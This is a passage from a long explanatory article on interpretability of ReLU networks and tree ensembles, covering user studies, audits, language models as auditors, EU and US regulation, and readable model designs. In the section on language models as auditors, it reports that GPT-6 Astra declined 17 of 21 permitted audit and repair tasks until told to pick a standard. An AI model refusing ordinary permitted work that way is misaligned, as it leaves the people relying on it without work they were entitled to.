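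Weights can still help people find mistakes. The researchers read the weights, saw that the model overvalued an extra bathroom, and designed the trap apartments around that flaw. They acknowledge that this would have been much harder with a black box. They also had time to study the model as a whole and were looking for a weakness. Seeing the weights hindered the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another.

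As in Lipton's pneumonia example, people need knowledge from outside the model to notice its mistakes. The apartment experiments suggest that seeing the weights can distract people from the facts that should make them suspicious. A linear model with eight features is simpler than almost any local linear model used in practice. For example, the FICO network's formulas have 35 weights each.

### Four feature scores from a whole ensemble

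More recent research uses realistic tree ensembles, but it shows people feature scores instead of the trees. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley values on boosted ensembles of 50 to 285 trees and on logistic regressions. Many of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

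For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the feature values. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each participant saw several kinds of Shapley values in random order. The kinds differed in how they filled in missing features.

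No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the kind, the odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, because the plausible values for the kind with the best result run from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people got 80% of cases right without an explanation, they would get between 77% and 87% right with that kind.

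Confidence did increase. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional Shapley values, 1.55 times as high with a counterfactual version, and 1.49 times as high with a baseline of average feature values. The paper's summary describes the increase as consistent, but the odds were only 1.11 times as high with marginal Shapley values, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

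A neural network trained to approximate Shapley values quickly produced the explanations. It was least accurate for conditional and counterfactual values, the two kinds that raised participants' confidence most. It ranked the same feature first as a slower, more careful calculation did in 63% of cases for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values, compared with 80% to 90% for the other kinds.

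Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. People made many more mistakes when the model's score was far from the truth, which is consistent with this bias, but those cases may also be harder for people. Higher confidence doesn't prove that participants followed the model more often, either. The reported effects are averages over all cases, so they don't show whether an explanation helped when the ensemble was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help.

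The study also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing explanations with automatic tests instead of human judgments. One such test measures how quickly a model's predictions become uncertain as supposedly important features are removed. Explanations that scored better on these tests were not clearer, and they did not come with more confident decisions. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which should be easier to understand, did not increase confidence either.

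### Lay people defer more than doctors

The largest recent experiments used images instead of tables. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diseases, with an AI system and several types of explanation. These included text written by a language model and heat maps that highlighted parts of the image.

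MIT IMES's summary of the results, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people's diagnoses became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the system. They trusted the language model's texts whether they were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. Incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department at Columbia, DBMI, is slightly more cautious and says the effect fades sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

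People can therefore become more accurate overall while catching fewer of an AI system's mistakes. If the system is right more often than they are, agreeing with it every time improves their accuracy, but they catch none of its mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to report results separately for the cases in which the system is wrong, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the unusual apartments.

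The doctors' results also suggest that knowledge of the subject protects people better than an explanation does. Physicians can compare the advice with their own diagnosis, which most lay people can't do. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings favour interfaces that make users commit to their own diagnosis before they see the system's. The third apartment experiment pointed to the same precaution.

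### What professionals like

Many studies measure whether professionals like or accept an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular specialists preferred SHAP to the alternatives. They liked its coloured bars, which gave a quick overview, although several needed help with the labels at first. They considered counterfactual explanations too complex and slow for routine work. Anchors gives a short rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same, and the specialists found this method clear but too narrow.

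Such preferences depend on what people need an explanation for. A loan applicant can act on a counterfactual such as "repay €15,000", but a doctor can't choose a patient's blood values. People may also prefer an explanation for the wrong reason. One clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Such a chart is reassuring, but a doctor learns more about a faulty model from one that contradicts their expectations.

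Acceptance has the same weakness as a measure, because accepting advice more readily is an improvement only if the advice is right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP values than when they saw the SHAP values or the result alone. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) also measured perceptions. Its ten clinicians compared three kinds of explanation for predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care.

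Even regular use of explanations doesn't show that people understand them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that, at a workplace that introduced AI-assisted shift planning, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of the schedule after an hour of training. Nurses who looked at them more often were also more satisfied, though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. Nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the scores correctly.

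### What nobody has tested yet

In these experiments, people saw small models in full but realistic models only in part. Slack and colleagues showed every calculation, but only for single trees, logistic regressions and networks with a few units. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used models with a single linear formula, as did Dervovic and colleagues. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whole ensembles, but showed participants four feature scores at a time and never the trees, rules or thresholds. The dermatology experiments used a realistic AI system, but gave people heat maps and texts rather than the formula that a network applies to an image.

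None of these studies asked people to find an error in a realistic ReLU network using its local linear models and their borders, or in a large tree ensemble using its extracted rules or effect charts. The methods in the earlier sections may help people do this, but the evidence so far consists of accuracy figures, examples the researchers chose themselves and trials with a few experts. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known flaw in a model, such as the excessive price per bathroom, and comparing how often auditors find it with and without the formulas, rules or charts.

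Experiments also tend to be short. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people received advice from an algorithm. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Over time, users may come to trust a system too much, ignore its alerts, or learn when to rely on it. In the Feedzai study, participants reviewed about 100 cases each on average, and got faster with practice but not measurably more accurate.

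Wang and Baiocchi recommend trials in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones shows how habits change the effect of the advice. Comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it shows whether using it made people worse at deciding for themselves. A bank whose loan officers rely on feature scores for years would need to know both.

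## What can auditors and overseers check because a model is made of pieces?

Unlike the people who priced apartments in the previous section's experiments, auditors have time, software and often the whole model. A computer can test a statement such as "a higher credit score never raises the predicted risk of default" against every formula a network applies to the borrowers on file, and show the auditor only the exceptions. It can also calculate exactly where a decision changes between two cases.

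### Slopes with the wrong sign

Lenders expect the risk of default to fall as a borrower's credit score rises. A computer can check this in a ReLU network by extracting the local linear model of each piece and looking for positive weights on the credit score. If there are none, raising the credit score can never raise the predicted risk, even when the change crosses into another piece, because the output doesn't jump at the border.

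In practice the computer usually checks only the occupied pieces, those that contain cases on file, which gives a weaker result. The earlier two-unit network with output 2h₁ − h₂ has slopes of 2, 1, −1 and 0 on x₁. Suppose x₁ + x₂ is above 1 in every case on file. The occupied pieces then have slopes of 2 and 1, so x₁ passes the check. But a case at x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.3 has an output of −0.3, and lowering x₁ to 0.5 raises the output to −0.2, because the case moves into an empty piece with a slope of −1. To rule this out, the auditor needs a solver, like those that find counterfactuals, that covers all possible activation patterns.

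In a tree ensemble, the auditor has to check the jumps instead of the slopes. The step curves described earlier are enough if each tree uses a single feature. If trees combine features, the direction of a jump can depend on the other features, so the computer has to compare neighbouring boxes.

An unexpected sign isn't always a mistake. Sudjianto and colleagues trained one network to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. After merging, the weight on x₂ was 4.1 in one group of pieces and −3.5 in another. This makes sense because moving outwards means raising x₂ on one side of the centre and lowering it on the other. The researchers also give 95% confidence intervals for these weights, 2.4 to 5.9 and −5.4 to −1.6, which help an auditor ignore signs that could be due to chance. The intervals are probably too narrow, though, because the standard formula assumes the groups were fixed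 in advance, and the algorithm chose them using the same data.

### Auditing a home-lending network

Sudjianto and colleagues applied these checks to a model of home loan defaults. Two of the five researchers worked at Wells Fargo, and they wanted to show that a bank could judge a network's conceptual soundness, which requires, among other things, that each feature affect the prediction in the way lenders expect. The dataset had a million records and 55 features, and the researchers altered it to protect confidentiality. About 1% of the records were defaults, so they balanced defaults and non-defaults, which left about 6,600 records for training.

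The network was tiny, with two hidden layers of five units each. Of its 1,024 conceivable activation patterns, 62 occurred in the training data. The largest piece held 2,303 cases, more than a third of the total. Fourteen pieces held a single case or only cases with the same outcome. In the researchers' charts of the larger pieces, predicted risk fell with a higher credit score and rose with a larger loan relative to the home's value, as lenders would expect.

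Merging reduced the 62 pieces to three groups, each with its own logistic regression. The AUC on test cases rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388, but this gain comes from a single run and is smaller than the typical variation between runs in the same paper's FICO experiment. Elsewhere, the paper gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which is slightly higher than the merged model's. The safest conclusion is that three formulas predict about as well as 62.

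| Group | Training cases | Share that defaulted | AUC within the group | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | 0.831 | Credit score, loan relative to home value |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | 0.680 | Whether the borrower is behind on payments |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | 0.987 | Whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis |

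An auditor can check three formulas against what lenders know far more easily than 62. The third formula needs caution, though, because its group contains only about 32 defaults, fewer than the number of features, and the researchers measured its AUC of 0.987 on the same cases they used to fit it. They attribute the importance of the crisis to the stricter standards lenders applied afterwards, which is plausible, but 32 defaults are weak evidence for it.

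A bank could also use the number of training cases in each piece to decide which applicants a loan officer should review. The 16 largest pieces of the home-lending network held about 91% of the training cases, so if the bank referred everyone outside those pieces, it would refer roughly one applicant in eleven. This would not help with the FICO network, because nearly every applicant would need manual review.

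### Exact borders along a line

Auditors may want to know how a decision changes between two particular cases. In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, presented ExactLine, a method that finds every border on the straight line between two inputs. They illustrate it with a small loan model that uses a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars:

- approval score = max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3)
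- extra premium = max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns 30 expects to earn 50 at age 30. Over those ten years, the first weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and the second falls from 4 to −2. The first unit switches on a third of the way along, at age 23.3, and the second switches off two thirds of the way along, at 26.7. Until 23.3, the approval score stays at zero while the premium falls from 4 to 2. By 26.7, the score has risen to 1 and the premium has fallen to zero. After that, only the score changes, rising to 2. These three segments describe the model's output at every point on the line.

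In a deeper network, the method repeats this calculation for the next layer within each segment. The number of segments could in theory grow very quickly with depth, but most units never switch on or off along a given line. The method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. It can also compute integrated gradients exactly, because the slopes are constant within each segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual approximation, which samples points along the line, had relative errors of 25 to 45%.

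They also tested ExactLine on ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It recommends a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports no conflict. Along a line of head-on encounters at different distances, the exact method found a band of "strong left" inside a stretch of "weak left", which a plot of sampled points missed. By combining many lines, they also found a large area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could make the network recommend a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

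More samples would probably have revealed both patterns, but an auditor doesn't know in advance how many are enough. ExactLine removes that uncertainty along each line it analyzes but guarantees nothing about inputs between lines, so someone still has to choose lines that matter, such as the same encounter at different distances.

### Rules for a control policy

An auditor can prove that a property holds for every input in a piece. The formula is linear and the piece has flat sides, so if the inputs have a limited range, the lowest and highest outputs occur at corners. In the two-unit network's piece where x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, the formula 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 equals 0 at the corners (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), so the output stays between 0 and 2 everywhere in the piece. To check a larger region, a computer has to repeat this for every piece the region touches.

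*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses the pieces to explain the decisions of control policies, which choose actions for machines such as autonomous ships. Its method takes rules from the network itself, whereas earlier methods often explained a simpler copy of the policy. To explain an action, the method lists the inequalities that define the piece containing the current input and adds the conditions under which the chosen action has the highest score. It then solves a small optimisation problem for each inequality to remove the redundant ones.

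To explain why the network did not choose another action, the algorithm first checks whether the network would choose that action anywhere in the current piece. If so, the explanation is the difference between the two actions' formulas. If not, the algorithm switches the state of one unit at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a piece where the network can choose the other action. It then reports the inequalities that separate the two pieces. In the worst case, it must try every combination of units.

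Suppose a ship's policy has a single unit, h = max(0, speed − distance), where speed is the closing speed in knots and distance is the distance to another ship in nautical miles. The score for "turn" is 2h, and the score for "hold course" is always 1. At a speed of 4 and a distance of 10, the unit is off and the ship holds course. The explanation for not turning is that speed is no greater than distance. But if the speed rises to 10.3, the unit is on and the ship still holds course, because the score for turning is only 0.6. The ship turns only when speed exceeds distance by more than 0.5. The explanation correctly describes the border between the pieces, but a captain would be wrong to conclude from it that the ship turns whenever speed exceeds distance.

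Larger networks produce longer rules, because every unit can add an inequality and each inequality can involve all the features. Woods and colleagues suggest also giving the range of each feature within the piece. Ranges are easier to read, but they describe a box, and most pieces aren't boxes. In the triangular piece above, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1. The point (0.9, 0.6) fits both ranges but lies outside the piece. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests with users. In the conclusion, Woods and colleagues describe the explanations as "arguably not very satisfying" because of the number and complexity of the inequalities.

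### Language models as auditors

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could tell what small networks did by reading their raw weights. They also reported that it could write working networks and repair a language model with 0.8 billion parameters by editing its weights. The Alan Turing Institute repeated the test with game-playing networks and got the same result. When the institute shuffled the weights, performance fell to chance.

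Critics disputed what these results meant. Matthew Honnibal argued that the report mixed up reading a small network's weights directly with analysing a larger model by running code. Others argued that simple inspection could match the small-network results, that one reported improvement depended on a weak baseline, and that reading weights did little to help predict the effect of an edit.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) summarise this dispute and test the two abilities separately. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks, they planted a relationship that medical knowledge could not reveal, such as a risk that starts rising once an arbitrary laboratory value exceeds 6. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe each network with a simple formula. A relationship counted as recovered if the formula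 gave it the right direction and at least half the right strength.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | 353 weights | 1,217 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Calculator with the weights | 3 of 3 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | – | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the "calculator", a tool that ran short programs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, including 12 on two further network sizes, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did as well when it could only query the network as when it had the weights. Reading and computing gave very different results on larger networks, which supports Honnibal's distinction.

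The failures without tools resemble the problem with local linear models. When GPT-6 Astra could not carry out the calculations it had planned, it worked out the slopes at one typical patient and applied them to everyone. The slopes were correct for that patient, but the resulting formula described the whole network poorly.

The units in these networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, so the networks weren't piecewise linear. The experiment shows that an auditor can learn a lot about a small model without any pieces to read. All the data were simulated, and the planted relationships had simple forms. The results may not carry over to ReLU networks trained on messy hospital records, or to tree ensembles.

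Liu and Yang also tested a more realistic audit. They trained a network on records that missed many deaths among female farmers over 65, as could happen if families took dying patients home. The network predicted odds of death for this group that were about a fifth of what they should have been, so a patient with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 12%. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified the group almost perfectly in all six runs. On a network trained on complete records, Astra raised one false alarm in six runs.

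Two other GPT models found the group but placed the age limit at 70, and a third missed it. A script without a language model found it in under a second and also placed the limit at 70. The researchers knew what kind of group to look for when they designed the script's search, whereas GPT-6 Astra designed its own search. In a separate study they cite, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy-planning networks by reading only their weights, but simple programs were faster.

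Correcting the network was harder. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra raised the group's predicted risk by nearly the right amount, but it changed other patients' predictions more than a simple script did. In three runs without tools, it was asked to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. It raised everyone's by 0.8, which minimises the largest error for any patient but makes the model worse for most of them.

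### What is left for human auditors

A network trained on incomplete records could have exactly the same weights as one trained on a group that really has a lower risk. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check the records or know that families take dying patients home.

People also have to decide what counts as unusual. Without further instructions, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because "lower than expected" has no meaning without a standard of comparison. It stopped declining when it was explicitly told to choose a standard itself. In a hospital or bank, the choice of standard affects which groups look mistreated, so someone should be accountable for it.

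Auditors also need to judge which findings matter. In networks without any planted relationship, GPT-6 Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were small but real features of the networks, which had learned them from noise in the training data. An auditor who ignored their size could mistake them for medical discoveries.

Access to the weights is still valuable when an auditor has to rule something out. Queries can reveal a broad pattern but miss a narrow one, as the sampled plot of ACAS Xu did. A dishonest owner can also hide bias from queries, just as they can from LIME and SHAP. If the auditor has the weights of a ReLU network or the trees of an ensemble, a language model could propose a suspicious group or region, exact software could check it, and the auditor could judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. Nobody has yet tested how well this combination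 works in practice.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The current text of *Article 13* on the European Commission's site requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The providers' instructions must give the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information that helps explain its output. Article 13 doesn't require providers to disclose every formula.

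According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by a decision have a right to ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

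A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed some of these duties. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

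The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, the right to an explanation. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) confirms that the amendment changes only the dates of duties it addresses. The right therefore already applies formally. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on it yet.

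### What American law requires

Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out how American lenders must explain a refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders must give the principal reasons, and these must be "specific", as a Federal Register notice on Justia (2024) summarises. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

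The CFPB addressed complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) but withdrew the circular in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the law and Regulation B. A later change matters more for auditors who look for discrimination. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the regulation stopped covering disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group, on 21 July 2026. An auditor can still check whether a network uses a protected feature directly. If all its first-layer weights on that feature are zero, the network doesn't use it, though other features may reveal the same information.

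American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. They expect the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical ways to assess the conceptual soundness of models whose theory is hard to evaluate. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

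### Matching explanations to duties

None of these rules names a particular method, so the following matches are judgements about what could help.

| Duty | Explanation that could help | What else the duty takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The direction of each feature's effect, and a list of thinly populated pieces | Accuracy figures, including for different groups |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A warning when a case lies in a thin piece or close to a border | Staff with the time and authority to override the system |
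| AI Act, Article 86 | The main feature scores and a counterfactual | A description of the system's role in the decision |
| Regulation B | Feature scores with a clearly chosen baseline | Wording that applicants can understand |
| US model risk guidance | Sign checks, counts of cases per piece, and a comparison with a simpler model | Comparing predictions with actual outcomes |

For Article 14, a short warning is probably more useful than a formula, as it was in the apartment experiments. A computer can generate the warning from the number of training cases in a piece.

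A counterfactual doesn't always give the principal reason that Regulation B requires. Suppose an applicant is 4 points short of approval. Compared with the average approved applicant, a short credit history lowers the applicant's score by 12 points and high debt lowers it by 5. Repaying the debt would be enough for approval, so a counterfactual that considers only changes the applicant can make now would mention the debt. But the principal reason for the low score is the short credit history. A lender could give both, as long as it makes clear which is the reason and which is advice.

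The same pair would also suit Article 86. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under that article must let people challenge decisions effectively. For example, someone can dispute a wrong debt figure if the explanation mentions the debt.

The home-lending study comes closest to a complete example for the bank guidance, since it checked the signs, found the thin pieces and compared the network with a simpler model. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to repeat these checks. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks validate such products. An auditor with query access could use a language model for part of this work, as in Liu and Yang's experiments. The guidance would cover the credit model but not the language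 model used to audit it, because generative AI is outside its scope.

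## Can models be built so that their pieces are readable from the start?

Auditors usually receive models that others trained for accuracy alone. Developers can make a model easier to audit by restricting its form during training, for instance to one curve per feature or a few linear formulas. On small datasets, such models often predict about as well as unrestricted ones. They can be much less accurate when features interact strongly, and some are still too long to read.

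### Rudin's argument and the replies

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable in themselves, rather than with black boxes that are explained afterwards. Rudin also argues that in many cases a readable model is no less accurate, so developers should prefer it, as Räz (2022) reports in *ML Interpretability*.

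A simplified explanation of a black box can be wrong wherever it differs from the model. The lender's short rule in an earlier section agreed with the ensemble 98% of the time but was wrong about an entire group of applicants. With a readable model, people can read the model itself instead of a simplified explanation. Even Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself" (quoted in Broelemann and Kasneci).

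The strongest objection to readable models is that complex models are sometimes more accurate. If a complex model detects more cancers, choosing a readable one instead leaves some patients' cancers undetected. Räz prefers a readable model to local explanations of a black box only if other things, including accuracy, are equal.

Readable models can also be misleading. A linear model's weights depend on which other features it includes, as in Lipton's flu example. Lipton adds that such a model may need heavily processed features to match a complex model's accuracy. Räz accepts this but argues that it is a problem for learning about the world from a model, not for understanding the model itself. That distinction is sound, but a doctor usually wants to understand the model and also learn about the world from it.

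In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026), training the same method on different parts of a breast cancer diagnosis dataset produced two rules that picked out almost the same patients, with an overlap of 0.987, where 1 means identical groups. One rule used the radius of cell nuclei, and the other used their area and compactness. Both rules are easy to read, but a doctor who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about which measurements matter. Another concern is that people in the apartment experiments who saw a simple formula were often worse at noticing its mistakes.

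### Two kinds of readability

Räz asks what lets a person grasp a model's whole function from inputs to outputs. In a linear model, each weight has a direct meaning and the contributions add up. Linear models are also the only models in which a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who tests a linear model around one input knows how it behaves around all the others.

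A person has to read a tree in the opposite order, starting with the division into regions and then looking up the values, because the prediction in one leaf gives no information about the next leaf. This works because a few yes-or-no answers describe each region. Only constant functions are both linear models and trees, and Räz concludes that readability has no single definition.

In this analysis, four things make a function harder to understand: more features, a larger model, more complicated curves for single features, and more complicated interactions. They don't combine into one score. A small tree can combine five features and still be readable because its interactions are simple.

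Additive models keep part of what makes linear models readable. An extra thousand euros of income has the same effect whatever the applicant's debt, but the effect can depend on the applicant's current income. Testing a change on one applicant is therefore not enough to learn a feature's effect, and a person needs to see the feature's whole curve.

MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), a method from 1991, combines aspects of linear models and trees. It builds a model from terms such as max(0, x − t), which have the same shape as a ReLU unit with a single input. If each term uses one feature, the model is a sum of bent lines, one per feature. MARS can also multiply terms for different features to capture interactions, but the model is then no longer piecewise linear. To choose the final model, MARS penalises the number of features and the number of splits. Räz notes that no theory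 determines how to weigh one against the other.

### One bent line per feature

*Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (Ravina, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at Google for producing such models. The method starts from a boosted ensemble with one step curve per feature, like the one described earlier. Because these curves often have many small jumps, an algorithm replaces each curve with a line of up to five straight segments. It adds the bends one at a time, each time choosing whichever of about 100 candidate positions reduces the error most, and then tries moving each bend to a better position.

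One of their models predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. In a version with two segments per feature, the age curve gives 3.13 points at age 18, 0.59 at 21, and −0.72 from 46 onwards. A 46-year-old therefore always scores 1.31 points less than a 21-year-old with the same record. Being 18 instead of 21 adds 2.5 points, almost as much as the 3.0 points added by having 38 prior offences instead of none. A judge could find these age effects in two lines of code and object to them, and an engineer could cap them by editing one number.

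The table compares these models with an unrestricted ensemble, whose trees can combine features. The ranking score measures how well a model puts the most relevant items first.

| Task | Measure | Unrestricted ensemble | One step curve per feature | Five segments per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | AUC (higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| FICO risk score | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 |
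| Web search | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 |
| Chrome Web Store | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 |

Banning interactions causes almost all of the loss on the FICO and web search data, while simplifying the curves causes almost all of it on the Chrome Web Store data. About half of the Chrome Web Store loss came from two features whose curves were too erratic for five segments to reproduce. Ravina and colleagues see this as a warning about the original curves, because a person couldn't have made sense of them anyway.

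They also argue that an exact chart can mislead. People tend to ignore small jumps, so two readers can understand the same model differently. A line with five segments makes this less likely. Readers may also want a curve that only rises or only falls, for example so that a longer time since a missed payment never counts against a borrower. Requiring this of all the curves raised the error on the FICO data from 3.494 to 3.693.

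In this case, training the bent lines directly worked less well than training a more complicated model first and deriving the simple one from it. On the web search data, direct training gave a ranking score of 0.405 with five segments and 0.419 with 20.

### A few linear formulas in a tree

Model trees, which have a linear formula in each leaf, can represent interactions, but choosing their splits is difficult. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the outcome is its distance from zero. An ordinary tree gains nothing by splitting at zero, because the average outcome is 0.5 on both sides. But zero is the perfect split for a model tree, because the outcome follows a straight line on each side.

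The direct way to choose a split is to fit two formulas for every possible split and compare the errors, but this takes too long when there are many candidates. Broelemann and Kasneci instead fit one formula to all the cases in a node. For each case, they calculate how the weights would have to change to reduce its error. They then choose the split whose two sides need the strongest changes, usually in opposite directions. In the example, cases above zero need a rising line and cases below zero need a falling one. An improved version rescales the features within each side before comparing splits. Without this step, the method would score a split at 0.5 higher than the perfect split at zero.

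The next table compares trees of up to eight formulas with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The first three rows give AUC and the others give R², all in percent.

| Task | One linear model | Ordinary tree | Model tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bankruptcy | 80.8 | 85.0 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Credit card default | 71.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Census income | 94.1 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
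| House prices | 77.2 | 78.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Visibility in weather data | 24.2 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 63.9 |

The model tree was at least as accurate as XGBoost on three of the eight datasets in the study. On the bankruptcy data, a tree with only one split and two formulas reached 88.6. On the census data, trees with splits predicted worse than a single linear model.

Eight formulas can still be hard to read. The house price data have 19 features, so the tree contains up to 152 weights. The census data have 507 columns, so a tree with eight formulas could contain more than 4,000.

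### A few linear formulas from a network

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) use a ReLU network to decide where each formula should apply. They train a deep network, then train a student network with one wide hidden layer (256 units for tabular data) to imitate it. An algorithm groups inputs with similar activation patterns in the student into a chosen number of regimes. They then fit a linear formula in each regime, mainly to the actual outcomes. Each prediction is a weighted average of the formulas, though usually one formula has nearly all the weight.

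| Task | Measure | One linear model | REALM | Original network | XGBoost | Regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Typical error (lower is better) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 50 |
| California house prices | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 0.461 | 150 |
| Forest type | AUC (higher is better) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 30 |

REALM was clearly more accurate than a single linear model, but its typical error for bike rentals was 59% higher than XGBoost's. Cheng and colleagues also report that REALM was more accurate than an additive model on all three tasks. That comparison is doubtful because their additive model had larger errors than the linear model on the first two tasks. An additive model can reproduce any linear model, so a well-fitted one should not do so much worse.

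REALM isn't short, either, because its formulas use nearly all the features. The house price model has about 1,200 weights. The age of the houses has a weight of +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another, so a reader also has to know which regime applies. In the basic version, the student network determines the regime. A variant replaces the network with one linear score per regime, and the formula with the highest score counts most. Its accuracy was similar, and a person can in principle follow every step.

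More regimes did not always help. The average error for bike rentals fell to 134.7 with ten regimes instead of 50. Cheng and colleagues also study an idealised version in which noise in the features can push an input into the wrong regime. They prove that the lead an input's own regime needs over the others to guarantee stability grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of regimes, so going from ten regimes to 150 raises it by about half.

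### Moving the borders during training

Training can also influence where a network's pieces form. Within a piece, the distance from an input to a unit's border is the absolute value of the unit's weighted sum divided by the length of its slope vector. For the unit max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (1, 1), the sum is 1 and the slope vector (2, 1) has length √5, so the border is about 0.45 away.

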